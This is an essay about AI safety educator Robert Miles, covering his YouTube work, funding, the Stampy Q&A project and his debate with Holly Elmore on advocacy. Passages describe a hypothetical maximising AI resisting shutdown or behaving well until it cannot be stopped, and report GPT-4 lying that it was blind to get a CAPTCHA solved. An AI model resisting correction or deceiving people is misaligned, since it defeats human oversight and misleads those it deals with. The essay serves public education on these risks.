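# Robert Miles on communicating AI safety, and YouTube as a form of outreach

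## Who is Robert Miles, and why does he explain AI safety on YouTube?

Robert Miles is a British video maker who explains AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. As a computer science undergraduate at the University of Nottingham, he concluded that artificial general intelligence, a machine about as broadly capable as a person, would probably arrive in his lifetime and would go badly by default. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2025, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that he then started a PhD because the problem needed researchers and researchers have PhDs. He never finished the PhD, but during it he began to appear on Computerphile, a computer science YouTube channel run by other people, where he talked about a danger that academic computer science mostly wasn't discussing. Those videos did well, and in 2017 he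 opened his own channel. He recalls that it had a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views, because Computerphile's viewers subscribed as soon as he mentioned it.

Computerphile is much larger than Miles's own channel. It had 2.53 million subscribers and 224 million views on May 16, 2025, according to vidIQ's *Computerphile YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers, and a top video with about 600,000 views, around the time he recorded the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles* in November 2023. He also narrates another channel, Rational Animations. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), in its grant report *April 2019*, credited him with coining "corrigibility", the term for an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. The LTFF has paid for much of his work and has links to effective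 altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

Miles gave one of his plainer accounts of AI safety to the host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). It centres on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose the owner of a company tells a very capable system to make the company's bank balance as large as possible. The owner also cares about staying alive, obeying the law and many other things, but the instruction mentions none of them, so the system can sacrifice any of them for a little more money. Adding the twenty most important ones to the instruction would still leave the twenty-first unprotected. This hardly matters with a program that only plays Go, because it deals only with the board and its owner can switch it off and fix the goal. A general system can reason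 about the off switch too. It earns no money when it is off, so it has a reason to stop people reaching the switch, or to behave well until they no longer can. Miles concedes that nothing real behaves exactly like this single-minded maximiser. His minimum claim is that nobody has a convincing technical argument that current methods will produce systems that act safely, and that the work of AI safety is to supply one.

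### The argument from status

Why put any of this on YouTube? Miles's answer, in the same interview, has more to do with status than with video.

Miles says that when people attribute an idea to a book in conversation, quite often they have only read a summary or blog post about it, or watched a video. He admits to doing this himself and doesn't blame anyone for it, since books take a long time to read and people are busy. But people name the most prestigious source "they think they can get away with", so plenty of people who got an idea from YouTube will credit the book, and hardly anyone does the reverse. Anyone who judges the influence of different media by what people say will therefore overrate books and papers and underrate videos.

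If experts care about their standing, they will write papers and books and leave YouTube to others. Someone who can accept what Miles calls "a bit of a status hit" therefore has a reason to make a career there, because YouTube has more influence than it appears to have and not much competition.

Miles offers no data for this argument, only his own observation and introspection. A researcher could check the first step fairly easily by asking people where they met an idea, then either quizzing them on material that is in the book but not in the popular videos or comparing their answers with their viewing histories. Greenberg adds a story about a successful author who suspects that most buyers read only a tiny part of his books. Even if the author is right, those buyers may have learned the ideas from a review or a friend rather than a video.

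The middle of the argument has a bigger gap, because it gives the direction of the error but not its size. If people under-report video, its influence is larger than they admit, but it could still be very small. View counts don't show the size either. Martin Percy, responding to a later attempt to work out the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos, objected that YouTube measures exposure and not effectiveness. Miles's own history also only partly supports the argument. According to the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show, he first took AI safety seriously after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. Much of that writing appeared as online essays, which are an informal medium like YouTube, but they are text rather than video.

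The claim that the field neglected YouTube is better supported, at least for its time. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund described Miles as the first skilled person in its community to work full-time on video. It is less clear that status explains the shortage. The fund's report emphasized skill, and its writer knew of nobody else in the community who had invested seriously in getting better at video. Miles similarly told Shapira that he realized he was good at explaining things when he noticed how many people explained technical ideas badly for no obvious reason. Experts may have stayed off YouTube because it looked undignified, or because most of them knew they would be bad at it. The gap has since narrowed. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, from February 2026, Shapira (2026) gave advice to the Frame Fellowship, a programme for people who make AI safety content.

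Two years before the podcast, Miles made a simpler and probably better argument in his application to the fund. People who work on AI safety keep having to explain the same few ideas, and a good video gives them something to send instead of "technical documents that people won't read". The argument holds even if everyone reports their sources completely honestly.

### Whom he wants to reach

According to the channel's description, reproduced on the listing site Upcarta, its videos about AI safety research are "for everyone". In the grant application, however, Miles said he wanted to reach "intelligent and technically-minded young people" and persuade them that AI safety is full of hard and fascinating open problems, that it is a real field of research and not science fiction, and that it is hiring. He also hoped to become a technical researcher himself, and making the videos would force him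 to read the papers and textbooks properly.

The Long-Term Future Fund recommended $39,000 for Miles. The writer of its report liked that he was trying to reach future researchers rather than the largest possible audience, and that he presented alignment to technical people as a computer science problem rather than a political quarrel. The organisers of the University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI* meetups similarly booked him to open a series that would go on to reading groups on research papers. Miles told Shapira in 2025 that he had since become more political, "small p political", because what people do about AI now seemed to matter more than the technical questions, though those still interested him most.

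Greenberg was astonished that videos on such technical subjects could draw close to a million views. Miles was not. In his view AI safety is the most interesting topic there is, by a wide margin, because it pulls together so many of the old questions of philosophy. To build an intelligent system that does good things, somebody has to work out what intelligence is, what people actually want and what it means for an outcome to be good. Philosophers have never had to finish by a particular date. Here there is a deadline, plausibly within the viewer's lifetime, and the stakes include human extinction. Given all that, he thinks, a video maker does not need to water the material down, and people overestimate how much simplifying an audience requires. (Grants and small regular payments from supporters also free him from chasing views, which helps.)

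The viewing figures partly support him. In 2019, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views, while those he made for Computerphile often passed 100,000, even on subjects like corrigibility and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved). Those are large numbers for such technical material, but Computerphile's viewers had already chosen to watch a channel about computers, and many of Miles's own subscribers came from there. The figures suggest that people who already like technical subjects will watch detailed videos about AI safety. They are weak evidence about the general public, though that may not matter to someone trying to recruit researchers.

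### Somewhere for viewers to go

By 2021, Miles was worried that his channel had no next step for the people it might recruit. He told Clearer Thinking that it was "not exactly a dead end" but that it led nowhere obvious. Viewers enjoyed the videos and would have liked to do more, but they saw nothing to do and got on with their lives, with something to talk about at dinner parties. YouTube's comment section didn't help because it handles long threaded conversations badly.

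His first remedy was a server on Discord, a chat platform, where viewers could talk to each other. At the time of the interview it had about a hundred members, all supporters on Patreon, a website where people pay creators small, regular sums. Some had already split off to start projects together. Miles planned to let more people in without lowering the standard of conversation.

The more unusual part was a bot named Stampy, after a stamp-collecting AI in an old Computerphile video. Viewers left far more questions under Miles's videos than he had time to answer well. Stampy searched the comments for questions and posted one in the Discord every few hours. Members argued over it, someone drafted a reply, and others could stamp the draft if they thought it was good enough. Once a draft had enough stamps, the bot posted it on YouTube as a reply to the original comment.

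Since these replies went out more or less in Miles's name, he did not want every stamp to count the same. The weight of a member's stamp depended on that member's score, which depended on the stamps other people had put on that member's answers. Miles fixed his own score at one. Greenberg compared the system to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking websites, in which a link from an important site counts for more, and a site is important if important sites link to it. This circularity is not a problem because the scores form a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve all at once.

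Miles did not spell out the exact formula in the interview, but a simplified version shows how such a system behaves. Let each member's score be shared out among the people whose answers that member has stamped, in proportion to the number of stamps. Miles, with a score of 1, gives half his stamps to Ann's answers. Ann gives half of hers to Ben, and Ben gives half of his to Ann. All their other stamps go to people who have never stamped Ann or Ben. Then:

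- Ann's score = 1/2 + (1/2 × Ben's score)
- Ben's score = 1/2 × Ann's score

Solving the equations gives Ann a score of 2/3 and Ben a score of 1/3. Ben has a say even though Miles has never stamped anything Ben wrote, because Miles rates Ann and Ann rates Ben. If a reply needs a total weight of 1, Miles can send it alone, or Ann and Ben can send it together. A hundred newcomers with no stamps cannot send it, since each has a score of zero.

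Miles told Greenberg he was not sure that fixing his own score was strictly necessary. It is necessary in this simplified version, because without the 1/2 that comes from Miles, the only solution gives Ann and Ben zero each. He also fixed it because it was his channel and he wanted his own idea of a good response to govern. The system therefore measures agreement with Miles, through one or more steps. It lets him delegate his judgment to people he has never checked personally, but it would pass along his mistakes just as efficiently.

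The collection of questions and answers outgrew the comment section. In 2022 Miles posted threads on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, inviting any question about the safety of general AI, "especially basic ones". The project then paid small teams of editors to improve the material for three months at a time. In autumn 2023 its team announced, in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, that the website AISafety.info had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. They asked readers to find errors before a full launch, when they planned to use Miles's channel to bring in a large audience.

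By 2023, AISafety.info was mostly other people's work. That year's funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, lists Miles as quality control manager, while Steven Kaas led the writers and volunteers built the site. Kaas reported 15,000 visitors in the previous 30 days, before any real publicity. When a commenter asked how the site differed from the videos, Kaas suggested that text could cover many more topics, link to further material and suit people who prefer reading. The application also described how the site might do harm, and the videos carry the same risk. Someone might come away convinced that AI will be enormously powerful without also grasping that alignment is hard, which would give them a good reason to build it.

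The site's answers cover the common questions, and the team built a chatbot, also named Stampy, for the rest. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the program searches a curated collection of writing on AI safety for relevant passages, feeds them to a large language model, and shows the model's summary with links to the sources. The chatbot still makes things up sometimes, so readers need the links to check its answers. Stampy is also no longer the only resource for interested viewers. On the Futurati Podcast, summarised in *Interview w/ Rob Miles*, Miles pointed newcomers to Cambridge's AI Safety Fundamentals course, a careers service, and a directory of courses and conferences.

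The project has since run short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal from Stampy's AI Safety Info, warned that "Stampy is about to die" and asked for $40,000, enough for three to four months of work. The appeal had raised $395. A skeleton crew was running the project on $6,000 a month, half the usual budget, and had committed to finishing an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. New articles, translations and short videos would have to wait for donations.

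## How does he try to be both accurate and accessible, and what does it cost him?

Miles told Shapira that his rule is that he can simplify a great deal but can never say a false sentence. He thinks this is easier than it sounds, because the central ideas of AI safety are not complicated and are interesting enough without embellishment. He has to catch mistakes in the script, because he can't do much about one in a video that a hundred thousand people have already watched, whereas the editors of AISafety.info can rewrite an answer when a reader finds a mistake in it.

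Miles simplifies mostly by cutting. He admires the essayist Paul Graham, some of whose essays are only three paragraphs long. He learned what to cut by answering strangers' questions on Reddit, where he could see which explanations bored people, where they got lost, and which questions he could answer before anyone asked. He doubts that anything can replace doing this a great many times.

He has also argued, in an online discussion about dull writing, that a conversational style is usually quicker to write than a formal one, so most writers could be more engaging with less effort. He made an exception for highly polished, gripping work, which may well take longer, and his own videos are that kind of work.

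The rule against false sentences doesn't stop a speaker from misleading an audience by leaving out a true sentence that would have changed the audience's minds.

### The Go program as a piece of explanation

Miles's unscripted Go example on Clearer Thinking shows how he tries to be both accurate and accessible. Greenberg had just compared AI systems to a car that is speeding up. Bad steering hardly matters at five miles an hour, but it matters enormously at 150. Miles agreed and added another distinction, generality, which he defined as the range of problems and settings in which a system can act. He then gave the example of a Go system, which in Greenberg's analogy is already at top speed.

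DeepMind's Go program is far better at Go than any human. Its goal of winning conflicts with its opponent's, and Miles assumes the opponent will lose. This does no harm because only a game of Go is at stake. Great ability and conflicting goals are therefore not enough to make a system dangerous, which a listener might not have gathered from the car example.

Miles brings up the off switch only after this. He says that for a general system, being turned off or given a new goal becomes "the equivalent of a Go move", something it can foresee and plan around.

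Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from its order. A sceptical listener is likely to think of superhuman programs that have never hurt anyone, so Miles raises one himself and uses it to isolate the property he cares about. To follow his point about the off switch, the listener only has to accept that good players take account of their opponents' moves, and doesn't have to imagine a machine that hates people or fears death.

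He leaves out how the program learned to play, which doesn't weaken the argument. Two other omissions matter more. Go is about the most reassuring example of a narrow system he could have chosen, because the game has no effect on anything outside it. A program that drives a car is also narrow, and it may kill someone before anybody reaches its off switch, even if it doesn't know the switch exists. A listener could conclude that narrow systems are safe. Miles did not say that, though he did say that misalignment in a weak system is not a huge problem.

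The example also conflates knowing about the off switch with having a reason to care about it. A chatbot can write a competent paragraph about being switched off, but that doesn't show that it has any lasting goal that would lead it to resist. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether it does. Miles limited the argument at the start to systems that are "sort of agent-like", meaning that they choose actions in order to achieve goals. His explanation is accurate about what follows if a system has goals of its own, but he reached the off switch several minutes after stating that condition, which makes it easy to forget the premise that a critic would attack.

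### Avoiding sensationalism

The Long-Term Future Fund supported Miles in 2019 partly because it trusted him not to embarrass the field. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, liked his technical framing and said Miles did not "tribalise" the subject by dividing machine learning researchers into good ones and bad ones. Habryka also thought Miles made the videos engaging without sacrificing quality for views. Miles often asked researchers at places like DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) which ideas needed better explanations.

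These reasons are consistent with each other. If the goal is to recruit people who already work with computers, insulting their profession is a bad start, but a creator who needs the largest possible audience will be tempted to do it because quarrels attract viewers. The evidence is weaker than the reasoning, because Habryka was giving a funder's impression of someone the fund wanted to support and did not describe checking any of the videos for errors.

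Miles's material has changed since then. His 2024 video about the previous year in AI still included the kind of technical example he had always used. GPT-4 could pass a test, which GPT-3.5 had failed, of whether it kept track of what another person knew. In another experiment, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was blind. But Miles also covered the researchers who wanted to slow or stop AI development until safety work caught up. And he talked about himself, saying that what had been mostly a fun and interesting hobby had suddenly become important, and that he found his possible influence frightening.

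In interviews he is blunter. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk used a quotation as the title of its 2023 episode with him, *There is a good chance this kills everyone*. Shapira's episode opens with Miles saying that the people who run AI companies believe they are building a god, see a double-digit chance that success will drive humanity extinct, and are going ahead regardless. That claim is sweeping by the standard of his rule, because he named nobody and the heads of AI companies do not all give the same odds. Miles told Shapira that he normally avoids interviews because he is much less coherent when he can't write and edit what he is going to say, and this claim may be an example.

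He was more careful about his own estimate of the risk. He thinks anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 10% or above 90% is overconfident, and that any figure in between is defensible. Most of his uncertainty is about people rather than machines. He is fairly confident that humanity will be fine if it makes all the right choices, and that it won't be if it ignores the problem.

He doesn't much like the question, however, and he explains why with an analogy that makes a strong claim sound like common sense. He asks people to imagine engineers arguing about the skyscraper they are building. Some think there is an 80% chance that it will collapse and kill everyone inside. Others call them doomers and say the chance is more like 2 or 3%. Anyone listening would want to stop the work whichever group was right. Shapira objected that there must be some level, perhaps one in 10,000, at which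 most people could reasonably stop worrying. Miles did not know what level engineers accept for a bridge, but he said that builders should have a technical argument that the structure will not fail, and should have checked its assumptions and logic. The remaining risk is then that the argument is wrong. He says nobody has such an argument for advanced AI.

The skyscraper comparison is fair on that point, but it leaves out two reasons for building AI. Many people hope to gain far more from AI than from a skyscraper, and some fear that someone less careful will build it first. Someone who gives weight to these reasons could accept everything Miles says about skyscrapers and still want to keep building AI.

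Miles also objects to the word "doomer", which Shapira uses cheerfully. "Doomed" implies a danger that people cannot escape, and Miles thinks this one is very escapable. When Shapira defended fearmongering, Miles replied that fear is a mistake only for people who are safe. He added that he wanted to tell people what was going on, not how to feel.

He keeps the subject respectable mainly through his manner. He told Shapira that a lot of people show "tremendous cowardice" by not saying what they think about AI because they want to be taken seriously. He feels the same pressure and tries to resist it. But he also values a reputation for levelheadedness, and thinks he would not be where he is if he had been screaming and shouting from the beginning. He would like more people to make noise about AI, partly "so that I can disagree with them when they're exaggerating".

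Miles's calm can itself give an inaccurate impression. A viewer who hears about human extinction in the tone of a nature documentary may reasonably conclude that the speaker isn't very worried. Miles told Shapira that he does not want people to take his calm to mean that everything is okay, and that a less even-keeled man in his position would be running in circles. A viewer who sees only the older technical videos will not hear that warning.

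It has also become harder for Miles to avoid taking sides. In the same interview, he said that he does not like to think of himself as being on a side, and regretted that the discussion increasingly looks like a fight between two sides. He also described the arguments against taking the risk seriously as "mostly cope", meaning wishful thinking, but immediately acknowledged that people in many disputes say the other side has no arguments, and that he was now doing the same. He says he keeps looking for good counterarguments because he would love to be wrong. This may not reassure machine learning researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, and they are among the people the fund was pleased to see him treat politely.

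### The best video on the subject

Miles told Clearer Thinking that he runs his channel "pretty poorly". He wants each video to be the best one on its subject, because otherwise he would send people who asked about the subject to someone else's video, and there would have been no point in making his own. So he works slowly, quite often throws away partly finished videos, and publishes at irregular intervals. Greenberg said that he sets the same standard for his own teams, but added that something only has to be the best for a particular audience; a researcher may be better off with the paper than with a video.

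The standard suits videos that people are supposed to send to each other, as Miles proposed in his application to the fund, because people tend to send the best one they know. It suits browsing viewers less well. Someone who watches whatever YouTube recommends isn't comparing explanations, so they will learn more from a fairly good video that Miles published than from an excellent one he abandoned.

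The standard, taken literally, also probably doesn't explain the slow pace. Hardly anyone else was making careful videos about AI safety when Miles began, so almost any competent video on a subject like corrigibility would have been the best available. His perfectionism, which he also admits to, more likely slowed him down. The literal standard is harder to meet now because more people are making such videos.

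YouTube rewards frequent uploads much more than quality. Miles could ignore this because in 2021 he earned nothing from the site. He described it as a free video hosting service and said he was very grateful for it.

### Advertising and patronage

Miles objects to advertising because it pays for attention, which gives creators who live on it a reason to maximize views and no comparable reason to explain anything well. He thinks television had the same problem long before YouTube. Science coverage on cable news was usually poor, while broadcasters with other sources of money, such as the BBC and America's PBS, could make much better documentaries. He regards advertising as an experiment that did not work out very well. Patreon is partly a return to the way artists used to support themselves, though they usually had a few rich patrons and he has many small ones.

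Advertising gives creators the wrong incentives, as the argument shows, but patrons influence them too. People who pay monthly for videos about AI safety already care about it, and they may prefer depth to an introduction they no longer need. Miles has also had a large patron of the traditional kind, the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund published the qualities it liked in his work, and a creator who needed the money could easily treat that as instructions. It doesn't seem to have constrained Miles much, since he became more political after the fund had praised him for keeping politics out.

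Before the fund gave Miles $39,000 in 2019, he had proposed in an earlier round to make videos with a group called RAISE. Habryka was sceptical of what RAISE was trying to build and preferred that Miles work on his own videos and help other organisations with theirs, but the grant left him free to choose.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles another $60,000 in 2020, about 15% of the $394,200 listed for that round in its *September 2020* (2020) report. Habryka, writing for the fund, treated the grant largely as a renewal and repeated the reasons from 2019. The main change was that Miles's videos seemed to be getting about five times as many views on average, usually more than 100,000. Habryka wrote that it would not be surprising if over 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through Miles's channel, but this was a guess, not a survey result. Habryka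 also saw at least a 5% chance that it was bad for the field to grow at all at that time, and trusted Miles to act sensibly if so.

Those two grants total $99,000. Miles has since put his total funding at roughly $300,000, based on an answer from an AI research tool, because he had not kept good track of it. If that figure is right, about two thirds of the money came from other grants, most of them presumably later. He paid for his earliest videos himself and remembers first asking for grants in about 2018.

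### Was he making enough videos?

The fund also posted its decisions on the Effective Altruism Forum, where some readers questioned the price. In 2019 one asked why the fund or MIRI didn't make the videos themselves, which the reader thought they could do quickly and for much less money. The people who replied firmly sided with Miles. They said that writing a good script and explaining things well on camera are both rare skills, and that Miles already had an audience, while a new channel would start with none. One person called $39,000 for a year's work "a bit of a steal". Another had been thinking of supporting Miles on Patreon and was glad to leave it to the fund, which was more tax-efficient. Some of the same people may therefore be behind both his grants and his Patreon income, so the two may not be independent sources.

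The objection in 2020 was better because it counted Miles's output, which was four videos on his own channel in twelve months. A reader suggested that the fund could find someone who explained fairly basic ideas equally well and would make many more videos, but conceded that videos might take much longer to make than they appear to. Others pointed out that Miles had also made three videos for Computerphile and a podcast on which he read out a newsletter about alignment research. The reader agreed that the Computerphile videos counted, but thought that reading a newsletter aloud was not much work.

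If a $60,000 grant pays for a year at that pace, each of the seven videos costs about $8,600. Counting only the four on his own channel raises the figure to $15,000. Both figures somewhat overstate the cost of the videos, since the 2020 grant was also for helping AI safety organisations with communication and the media.

One defender of the grant compared Miles with some of the most successful explainers on YouTube and concluded that his output was fairly standard. By this person's count, the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown and the general explainer CGP Grey had each released ten highly produced videos in the same period, and the science channel Veritasium had released fourteen. Miles's total was only seven, and that includes videos for a channel that other people run. Another commenter worked out that 3Blue1Brown had averaged closer to twenty a year since 2015, and suspected that the pandemic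 had slowed everyone down. In Miles's favour, he had other work to do, and he was explaining a young field in which experts disagree about the basics. The comparison suggests that careful explainers are slow, but it doesn't show that he couldn't have been quicker.

The argument from his audience was stronger. The same defender guessed that a newcomer would need three to ten years to build a comparable following, and that paying an established creator to risk theirs by changing subject would cost $300,000 to $1 million a year at first. These numbers are also guesses, but Miles would still be much cheaper even if they were several times too high. An employee of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, expected that most YouTubers would distort the ideas badly enough to do more harm than good. The employee added that the fund mostly chooses among the people who apply, so it could reasonably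 support Miles even if somebody better existed. The original objector was largely convinced in the end.

One suggestion from that discussion was that Miles fill the gaps with question-and-answer livestreams and short videos on whatever he happened to notice. These would have taken little effort and suited YouTube, but he dislikes publishing unscripted remarks, and the videos would not have been the best on their subjects.

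He has not become noticeably faster at making videos. The 2024 video covered the whole year since his previous one. A July 2025 copy of the YouTube listing for his channel, *Robert Miles AI Safety*, shows a 24-minute career advice video posted about two months earlier. That summer he told Shapira that he had more planned, mostly replies to mistakes he kept hearing. He also has a second channel, and keeps wondering whether to move one of its videos to the main one. In that video he argues that reality does not "grade on a curve", so humanity may face a solvable problem and still not be organised enough to solve it.

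Money has been less of a problem for Miles than for AISafety.info, whose writers have sometimes helped him with scripts. A commenter who compared the two said that, as far as they knew, Miles was not urgently short of funds but would soon have to apply for more. When Miles added up his grants, the total was lower than he had thought. He concluded that he was not good at asking for money and should have been spending more of it.

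## Should the field address the public, and is explaining enough?

Oliver Habryka thought that if the 2020 grant to Miles turned out badly, the most likely reason would be that the videos had succeeded in bringing more people into alignment research at a time when growth was bad for the field. He saw at least a 5% chance that growth at that time would be bad.

The Long-Term Future Fund's report names the dangers in one sentence, but it's easy to infer how they would work. A few dozen researchers who know each other can agree to keep quiet about a result that would mainly help people build AI faster, but several thousand probably can't, because any one of them who disagrees can publish it. Bad ideas may also become popular, because newcomers learn a lot from each other and a bad idea can spread faster than a good one if it's easier to repeat. If people join without the background or talent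 to contribute much, experienced researchers may spend their time correcting them.

Habryka thought all this fairly unlikely, and considered the videos one of the best introductions to the field because they described it accurately. Their accuracy is a decent answer to the worry about bad ideas, but teaching a large number of newcomers well makes them only slightly easier to coordinate. Habryka trusted Miles to stop making videos if growth turned out to be harmful, but Miles couldn't undo the effects of videos people had already watched.

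Miles has the same worry. He told Shapira in 2025 that coordination gets harder as more people become involved, and that many people have understood only half the message, about how powerful AI could be. He asked Shapira to imagine a physicist in the 1930s who is the only person to realise that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb capable of ending civilisation, and asked whom the physicist could warn without prompting somebody to build it. Shapira mentioned Leo Szilard, who went to Einstein, and through him to the American president, because he feared Germany would build the bomb first. Miles had no answer. But the story supports silence only while hardly anyone has had the idea, and Miles also told Shapira that AI companies had become fairly open about trying to build superintelligence.

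### "Careful Now"

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, remembers a less high-minded reason for the silence. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and organised two protests in 2023, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she had asked people in effective altruism early on why they didn't talk to the public about the danger. They told her that the subject was so weird that it put people off, that looking weird was bad for the community, and that they should just fix the problem themselves. Then ChatGPT came out, an open letter proposed a six-month pause, and polls found that most American adults were in favour.

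On September 29, 2023, Elmore and Miles attended a protest at Meta's building in San Francisco. The protesters wanted Meta to stop sharing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who has the weights can run the system. Miles's sign read "Careful Now". He wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and still fully endorse.

He explained the problem a few weeks later in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which the LessWrong user jacobjacob hosted. Miles admitted to a gut feeling that "advocacy is dumb", because activists yell slogans that are too simple to be true, as loudly as they can. He didn't know how far he endorsed that feeling. His more serious objection was that advocacy asks for a particular political action. He thought there was at least a 20% chance that any given policy would make things worse, so yelling for it felt almost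 dishonest to him.

A policy with a 20% chance of backfiring may still be worth adopting if the other 80% is good enough. Miles objected to the yelling because it implies a confidence he didn't have. Elmore replied that people who see the words "Pause AI" come away thinking that AI is dangerous and that not building it is a real option, rather than with a detailed policy in mind. An advocate can be confident of that message while remaining unsure how a pause should work. When Miles suggested that campaigners sacrifice some correctness to win wider support, she said that they give up specificity instead, and that a vague statement can still be true.

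This is a good reply if audiences do take away the broad point. Elmore's experience at Meta suggests that they don't always. She had thought the message about model weights was simple, and the amount of confusion astonished her. Some people disliked the activist tone, others found the message too technical, and someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build models as good as Meta's. She concluded that the message should have been simpler, because people in a heated argument will misread anything that can be misread.

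A later protest, outside OpenAI, had a similar problem. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore admitted to "the stupidest kind of mistake" in a press release, and other publicity repeated the error. The organisers had planned a general protest and later added a narrower demand about OpenAI's revised usage policy and its contract with the Pentagon. Elmore wrote that most onlookers would only know about the main demand, which is always "Pause AI".

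### What would a pause stop?

"Pause AI" is ambiguous too. Elmore liked it partly because it was hard to misread as a call for something dangerous. Miles thought people could read it as a call to stop all AI, including narrow systems that would save or improve a great many lives. He thinks most AI has been good and that society can handle its problems in the usual way. When a company releases a biased system, people complain, governments step in, and the company fixes it. If every developer had to prove in advance that a system had no problems, many other problems would stay unsolved for longer.

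Elmore answered that she did mean a pause in development and deployment. She wanted developers to have to show that AI is safe, rather than others having to show that it is dangerous, and she wasn't much concerned if people came away with a picture of AI biased toward danger. She and Miles therefore disagreed about the policy as well as the wording. Other supporters of the same slogan want something narrower. When Miles repeated his complaint in 2025, Shapira told him that most people in the movement only want to stop the most advanced systems from becoming more capable, and that everyone could keep their Spotify playlists. Supporters' disagreement about whether the slogan covers narrow AI lends weight to Miles's complaint.

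He also objected to collecting every available complaint about AI. He argued that ordinary technology gets people more of what they want, which usually turns out well, while a general AI system might get more of what *it* wants. That argument doesn't apply to the internet or the car. If campaigners add arguments that also apply to those technologies, opponents can answer the weakest one and appear to win. Elmore agreed that this was a danger in debate, but doubted that it mattered in a campaign, where people can support a pause for any reason, including worry about their jobs.

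In 2023 there were so few campaigners that a single group had to cover a wide range of opinion, and Miles felt he couldn't criticise it too much. He would rather have had a separate group of proud Luddites that he could yell at.

### The clean room

Miles's underlying worry was that campaigning harms the campaigner's own thinking. He compared careful thinking to making semiconductors, where workers wear masks and pass through an airlock to keep dust out, and politics to mud wrestling. Wrestling may be just as valuable a skill, but he didn't think anyone could do both at once. Someone trying to win chooses a phrase because it persuades people, forgets why they chose it, and ends up believing it. A person can choose truth or political effectiveness, or try to switch between them, but Miles thought switching wouldn't work because keeping one's honest beliefs in a separate compartment is already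 a kind of dishonesty.

Elmore thought that people can switch perfectly well, and that rationalists, the community around LessWrong, are often paranoid about it. One commenter went further than Miles, arguing that nobody recovers from deliberately deceiving themselves. Elmore replied that people recover all the time, and that otherwise no one could be rational.

Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how often campaigning corrupts people's judgment. Miles did say that he notices these distortions in himself, even though he is only trying to explain things. Explaining can therefore distort judgment too, and a researcher who wanted to know how much worse campaigning is would need to compare the two.

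Miles also doubted that activism achieves much compared with technology. He guessed that reliable birth control had done more for women than campaigning for their rights, and that cheap clean energy would do more for the climate than protest. Elmore answered that AI campaigners only need to buy time, and that far more people can campaign than can do technical research. When a reader brought up covid, which counts somewhat against his view, Miles conceded that humanity had "smashed the technical problem out of the park" and still failed overall because of politics.

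### "Nobody else will actually do it"

Elmore and Miles agreed most closely on why they do their jobs. Elmore said people who would never run a protest kept messaging her about how she should have run hers. She had looked for a campaign to join but found nobody in the Bay Area willing to campaign in public. Miles said he had felt the same about YouTube for years. He doubted that he was the best person to explain AI safety, but nobody else was trying. He was baffled that researchers put so little effort into writing clearly, since they probably won't be the ones who build a general AI system, and their work will matter only if other people understand it.

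This is a good reason to start something that is missing, but it doesn't show that it's worth doing. It may be missing because it's a bad idea, which was roughly what Elmore's critics believed.

Miles and Elmore both shifted a little. During jacobjacob's dialogue, Miles said he was convinced that a pause would be better than no pause, but not that advocating one would be better than not advocating it. By the end he was inclined to think that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy seriously was a failure of rationality, though he was "not completely sold". He still didn't want to do it himself, but he wanted somebody to. Elmore kept her view of protests and came away surer that the aversion she had sensed was real, because Miles was willing to tell her what others wouldn't. She didn't want him to change what he was doing or to care less about accuracy.

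### Reach or nuance

Several readers of the dialogue thought Miles was asking too much of a slogan. One used Wittgenstein's idea of language games, in which a statement's meaning depends on the activity it belongs to, to argue that people know what a protest is and don't read a placard as a complete account of somebody's beliefs. Another argued that a movement that insists on nuance will stay small, because the general public won't follow a complicated argument and the powerful people who could follow one don't go to protests.

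The best reply accepted that there is a trade-off and pointed out two drawbacks of a dumbed-down message. It will lose the engineers and researchers who build AI, and it may win the public over to the wrong thing, so that politicians respond with something showy that doesn't reduce the danger. The first drawback matters more to Miles than to Elmore, because Miles set out to reach technical people.

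A supporter of simple messages answered that nobody can steer governments precisely anyway. There are many more ways to hold AI back than to speed it up, the supporter argued, so a crude push in roughly the right direction may be enough, though it would cause a lot of collateral damage. The critic replied that quiet work with policymakers was already producing results, and that a crude slowdown would leave AI to whichever country or company cares least about safety. They seem to disagree mainly about whether almost any restriction would help. If so, a campaign can be vague. But a placard can't convey the details of a policy, and those matter a great deal if a badly designed restriction would hand the lead to someone worse.

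Other readers argued over exemptions for narrow AI. One compared general AI to a flight home that has a 10% chance of crashing, and narrow AI to texting the family instead, to argue that nobody should ban texting to stop the flight. The reply was that companies will look for loopholes, and if the law exempts narrow systems, somebody will describe a very capable general system as technically narrow. That is a decent argument for a broad rule, but the loss of useful systems would be just as great.

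### Working inside the companies

By 2025 Miles was more willing to talk about policy, but he still disliked slogans. He told Shapira that a slogan people can chant almost has to be "not quite true", and that his own sign would be mostly footnotes. He would pause progress toward general AI and superintelligence, not all AI. Shapira objected that people wouldn't understand the slogan "Pause AGI".

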